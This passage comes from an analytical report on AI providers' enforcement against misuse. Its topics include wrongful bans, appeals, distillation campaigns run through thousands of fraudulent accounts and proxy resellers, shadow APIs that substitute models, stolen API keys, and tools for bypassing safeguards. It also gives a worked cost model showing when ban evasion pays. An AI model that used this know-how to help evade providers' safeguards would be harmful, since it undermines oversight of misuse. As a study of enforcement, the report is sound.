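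The same problem affects Anthropic's figures. If the people who appealed in early 2026 were typical of everyone it banned, and its reviewers were always right, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. Both assumptions are doubtful. An innocent company that depends on Claude has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account, which would make the true number lower. But an innocent person who had barely used Claude might switch to a competitor without appealing, which would make it higher. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans, or about 0.4%, were wrongful, but the counts don't set a useful upper limit.

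The outcome of an appeal also depends on who reviews it. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the systems that detect violations and also handles appeals. A different person on the team may read the appeal, but is likely to interpret the rules the same way. If that interpretation is wrong, for example because it treats routine security testing as an attack, the reviewer will repeat the error. Outside reviewers might catch it. The EU's dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, compared with the 30% that platforms reversed themselves. But people choose which disputes to take to outside bodies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of independent review.

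### Cutting off a whole organisation

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that the suspension email gave no details of the violation and that the only way to appeal was through a Google form. Employees lost their conversation histories and the integrations their daily work depended on. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly, and the company got its access back after 15 hours.

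Anthropic apparently suspended Belo because of a false positive. The OECD entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, treats the restoration of Belo's accounts as confirmation. Restoration alone is weak evidence, because a company might also restore access to end bad publicity. Tom's Hardware couldn't tell whether Anthropic would have corrected the mistake as quickly without the public complaint.

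In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an anonymous employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar suspension the same month. About 70 people received separate emails, each with a form for a personal appeal. The employee first assumed that the ban was individual and tried to remember what might have caused it. Colleagues then compared notes and realised that the whole company had lost access, with no warning to its account administrators. The post gives only the employee's side, but it shows how notifying the wrong people can waste the first hours of an appeal. Anthropic's support page now describes a separate procedure for organisations, in which members in good standing can see that their organisation is on hold and request a review.

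Neither case shows that Anthropic punished a whole company for one user's conduct, although its commercial terms allow it to do so. At Belo, the suspension mainly affected the company's own staff. When a provider suspends a business that builds on its API, that business's customers lose the product too, and they can't appeal.

In posts on OpenAI's developer forum, two businesses suspected that other people's conduct had led to their bans. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer in Britain whose apps gave the public access to OpenAI's models suspected that some users' locations had caused the ban. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company that used the API for three demonstrations on its website suspected that someone had stolen its key, and said OpenAI had rejected its appeal. OpenAI's account of these cases isn't public, and a customer who had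 broken the rules could give the same explanations. But both explanations are plausible, and if they are true, a narrower sanction, such as blocking some users or disabling one key, might have been enough.

A deployer can limit the damage from a wrongful ban by keeping a second provider ready. Molina concluded that companies should never rely on a single provider, and people commenting on the case gave similar advice. But a company that has built its work around one provider's integrations may have to redo much of it for the second. A backup provider that protects a company like Belo would also help a seller of forbidden essays keep operating after a justified ban.

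### What providers disclose about enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Part of the fall may have come about because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. But the added companies can't explain why OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two, since all four were scored in both years. Most of the indicators cover matters other than enforcement, such as training data and computing power, so a low total doesn't show that a company hides its enforcement record.

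Two of the 100 indicators cover whether a company discloses how it enforces its usage policy and how often it does so. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on only two others, which concerned rewards for reporting flaws and the retention of data. OpenAI therefore disclosed no more than Anthropic on either enforcement indicator.

OpenAI's page on content moderation, updated in May 2026, describes the process but doesn't give the number of accounts the company bans or restores. EU law requires OpenAI to publish some numbers, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists only services such as ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the developer forum, not the API. According to the letter, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so even the figures for ChatGPT would overstate how many people lost access. Anthropic's EU report also leaves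 out its API.

To judge how well providers treat deployers, outsiders would need to know how many business accounts reach each enforcement step, from warning to termination, with separate figures for customers who lost access after one user's conduct or a stolen key. They would also need to know how many appeals the provider decided, how long the decisions took, and whether it reversed bans because of its own mistakes or because customers had fixed the problem. Apple already explains each reversal in its EU business complaints and gives the average handling time, about four days in the latest report. Explaining each reversal takes little effort with only 48 complaints, but a provider with more could publish totals.

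Even these figures would omit wrongful bans that nobody appeals. To find them, a provider could give a random sample of its business bans to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions and who could question the customers. If they examined 400 bans and judged 20 wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, plus or minus roughly two percentage points. At an hour per case, the review would take one person about ten weeks.

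## How banned users return and how access is resold

A ban closes an account, but the person behind it can open another one, buy access from a reseller or use a stolen key. The provider may then mistake that person for a new customer or an existing one in good standing. The share of sanctioned use that resumes (r in the enforcement formula) depends on how much money and effort a violator needs to come back and how much they gain by it.

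### What a replacement account costs

A ban deters a violator only if a new account costs more to set up than it earns before the provider bans it. Suppose an unauthorised reseller spends $20 to set up each account and makes $10 a day by selling access through it. If the provider takes five days to ban an account, the reseller earns $50 from it and clears $30, so it will keep opening new ones. If the provider banned 1,000 of these accounts at once, the reseller would spend $20,000 replacing them and earn that back in two days.

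If the provider banned each account after a day and a half, the reseller would earn $15 from it and lose $5. An identity check that raised the setup cost to $60 would also make the business unprofitable, even if detection still took five days. The provider could also make each account less useful, so that it earned, for example, $3 a day. The reseller would then earn $15 from it in five days, which is less than the account cost to set up.

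These prices are invented, and the result depends on the violator. A seller of forbidden essays who makes $300 a day from one account would pay $60 for a new one. The provider would have to ban each account within about five hours to make that business unprofitable.

Unlike honest deployers, professional violators expect to lose accounts and treat them as a running cost.

Making new accounts harder to open also puts off legitimate customers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that leading AI companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success", and that they have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products.

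### Three campaigns to copy Claude

The most detailed public figures on replacement accounts concern distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

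The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. A busy homework app could send 670 requests in an hour, so the average account would not have stood out by volume.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies had no legitimate access and used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic wrote that when one account is banned, a new one replaces it.

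Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their services. Metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

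This evidence is plausible, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them. It also had a political interest, since it argued in the same post that distillation strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China. According to TechInformed, RAND researcher Austin Horng-En Wang suggested that building this case might explain the timing of Anthropic's announcement. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it downloaded pirated books for training. The settlement weakens Anthropic's standing to complain, but it is irrelevant to whether the accounts were fraudulent.

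Critics also questioned how much the copying helped. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in one training set for Olmo 3, an openly published model. But it called quantity a crude measure, because training on another model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. A follow-up, *The distillation panic*, warned against hasty policies that would make an ordinary research method look like a crime.

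### More traffic after the bans

Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee on June 10 that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to carry out 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day. Anthropic also said the campaign had continued after a White House warning against the practice, according to the site's *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026).

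By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies. The table compares Anthropic's February figures with those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The seventh, SenseTime, is missing from the table because Anthropic gave no count for it.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
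| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February total. Anthropic didn't say how long the February campaigns had lasted, and it may have become better at spotting such campaigns. But if its attributions are right, neither a ban nor public exposure stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot.

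Alibaba had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so rival companies were apparently buying access from the same resellers.

SenseTime got some of its Claude conversations by buying transcripts from data vendors. Buying transcripts doesn't require a Claude account, so Anthropic can't prevent it by banning the buyer.

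Chinese commentators and officials rejected the accusations. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng called the Alibaba claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

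In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports China's reply that its AI sector had made its progress independently. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claim, some of whom pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Moonshot could have made those innovations and also sent Claude millions of requests through fake accounts. Only the use of fake accounts matters for how well bans work, and outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's records.

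### Making a return less profitable

Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. But much of the reduction probably came from making each account less useful.

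Distillers most want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full reasoning records scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic now restricts access to the full records and uses classifiers to block attempts to extract them. It also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying and charges them for blocked requests. In the example above, if the value of an account fell from $50 to $5, a $20 replacement would no longer be worth buying.

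Anthropic called this early evidence, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the reduction as applying to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which doesn't measure how many distillers gave up or how many ordinary answers they still collect. Protecting the reasoning also doesn't stop an essay seller, whose customers want only the essay. The improvement may not last unless enforcement continues, since banned ads at Meta rebounded within months of a cut in enforcement.

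The new safeguards cause some problems for honest developers. Anthropic warned that integrations that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation might need changes. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but developers pay for those too. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic, 许 reported. It acknowledged that doing nothing would have been easier, because distillers are paying customers.

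Anthropic was more willing to give up this revenue than Meta was to give up money from scam advertisers, perhaps because distillation helps competitors. The same concern has led rivals to cooperate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The Hacker News reported that Google had already disclosed more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting Gemini's reasoning.

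Sharing information among providers helps because one proxy network can hold accounts with several of them. But competitors that share information about customers may worry about antitrust law, which Anthropic asked the government to clarify. The arrangement also targets distillation, so it may not stop an essay seller who moves from OpenAI to Google after a ban.

### Shadow APIs and relays

Shadow APIs sell access to providers' models without disclosing how they get it. Their customers include people in countries where the provider doesn't operate, people without an accepted payment card, and people looking for a discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of these services.

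Auditors examined 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences that used language model APIs, and found that 21 of them used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these APIs and traced 17 services that had been used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Many of the researchers worked in places such as China, where some providers don't sell access. They were mostly doing ordinary research, and the auditors did not treat use of a shadow API as misconduct in itself.

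Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 resale services, so a provider would have to identify them before suing. Four services had shut down by the time of writing, but that doesn't show that enforcement worked, because a reseller can close and reopen under another name.

The researchers then tested three of the services in detail. They compared answers from 24 endpoints with the characteristic answers of the models those endpoints were supposed to provide. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the test. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three services. The test is probabilistic, so a failure suggests but does not prove that the service substituted another model. Zhang and colleagues did not extend these results to the other 14 services.

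If a reseller substitutes a cheaper model, the request never reaches the provider's filters. A business may then believe and advertise that its product is built on GPT-5, even though OpenAI has no connection to it. Such a substitution might also explain the ChatGPT label on Alilo's talking rabbit.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. Answers differed noticeably from the official API's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive at best.

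The researchers found relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches, so the sample was not random. They included only relays that had an English interface, took cards or PayPal, and accepted a deposit of $15 or less. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. A customer therefore can't rely on a single check of a relay a month later.

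Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. They may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count, but the tests couldn't show which. If they added instructions, the provider received a prompt that neither the deployer nor the end user had written, and could blame the wrong party for its contents.

### Many users behind one account

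A reseller hides its users much as an ordinary deployer does, but no contract makes the reseller responsible for them. Anthropic found one account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used the account to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

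When a reseller puts a dozen customers on one account, the provider can learn little about any one of them from the account's history. Suspicious requests from one customer make the others look worse and are themselves harder to spot among the ordinary requests. Banning the account cuts off all the customers, but the reseller can move them to another one within minutes, and they may not notice.

A large reseller can also spread one customer's requests over so many accounts that none collects enough flags to be investigated. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also demand identity documents from accounts that show signs of resale, and bans those that fail the check.

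Resellers also serve businesses whose products the provider forbids. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to run over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio relied on resellers to obtain and replace its access. Its system prompt read like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic banned a set of throwaway organisations along with accounts held by the studio's employees.

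In some cases the end users didn't know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, sent internal code and working passwords. These people had never agreed to Anthropic's usage policy and had no reason to read it. If one of them had broken it, Anthropic could have banned only Moonshot's fraudulent accounts.

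### Stolen keys and Microsoft's lawsuit

A stolen API key costs the thief little, and the victim pays for the use. It also comes with a legitimate company's history, which can conceal misuse. If a company normally spends $100,000 a month, a thief who runs up $200 a day in charges adds about 6% to the company's bill, which could look like ordinary growth.

Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that people had stolen keys from its Azure OpenAI customers, according to Paganini (2025). The group behind the misuse, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, included builders, distributors and users of tools for getting around the service's safeguards, according to Information Security Buzz. The users made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

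Microsoft could replace the stolen keys itself, but that would not stop the people who sold the tools, so in December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft asked for permission to seize the group's infrastructure and software. Microsoft also obtained a temporary restraining order, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services*.

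In early 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, The Record reported.

The lawsuit let Microsoft target the group's own equipment and exposed some of its members. Both make it much harder to start again than losing a key does. But Microsoft took about five months to sue after discovering the thefts, and it would have trouble collecting damages from someone in Iran. A provider can sue a few prominent groups, but it could hardly bring a case over each of 25,000 fake accounts.

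Key theft has continued. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole AI keys while breaking into companies, then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic banned some distillers within two hours, but these thieves had the advantage of using a real customer's key.

### Moving to another model

Some banned users don't return to the same provider because another model meets their needs. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

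Open-weight models are harder to control. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, explain that developers can monitor a closed model wherever customers access it, but can't monitor an open one after it is downloaded. A developer can require contact details and acceptance of a usage policy before the download. This gives the developer a record of who obtained the model, but no way to withdraw it from someone who breaks the policy.

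Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting company to run it for them. That company can see their traffic and ban them, but they can then run the same model through another host and keep their product almost unchanged.

A ban's effect therefore depends on what the violator needs. A seller of school essays loses little by switching models, because many models write well enough. Someone who needs the strongest available model to find software flaws may have to settle for a weaker one, in which case the ban reduces the danger even though the misuse continues. The formula counts both cases as resumed use.

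Distillation could narrow that gap. Anthropic warned that if companies openly release models distilled from Claude, Claude's capabilities will spread without its safeguards. People Anthropic has banned could then download some of the capabilities they lost. How much they would regain depends on how much distillation improves those models, which Anthropic and its critics still dispute.
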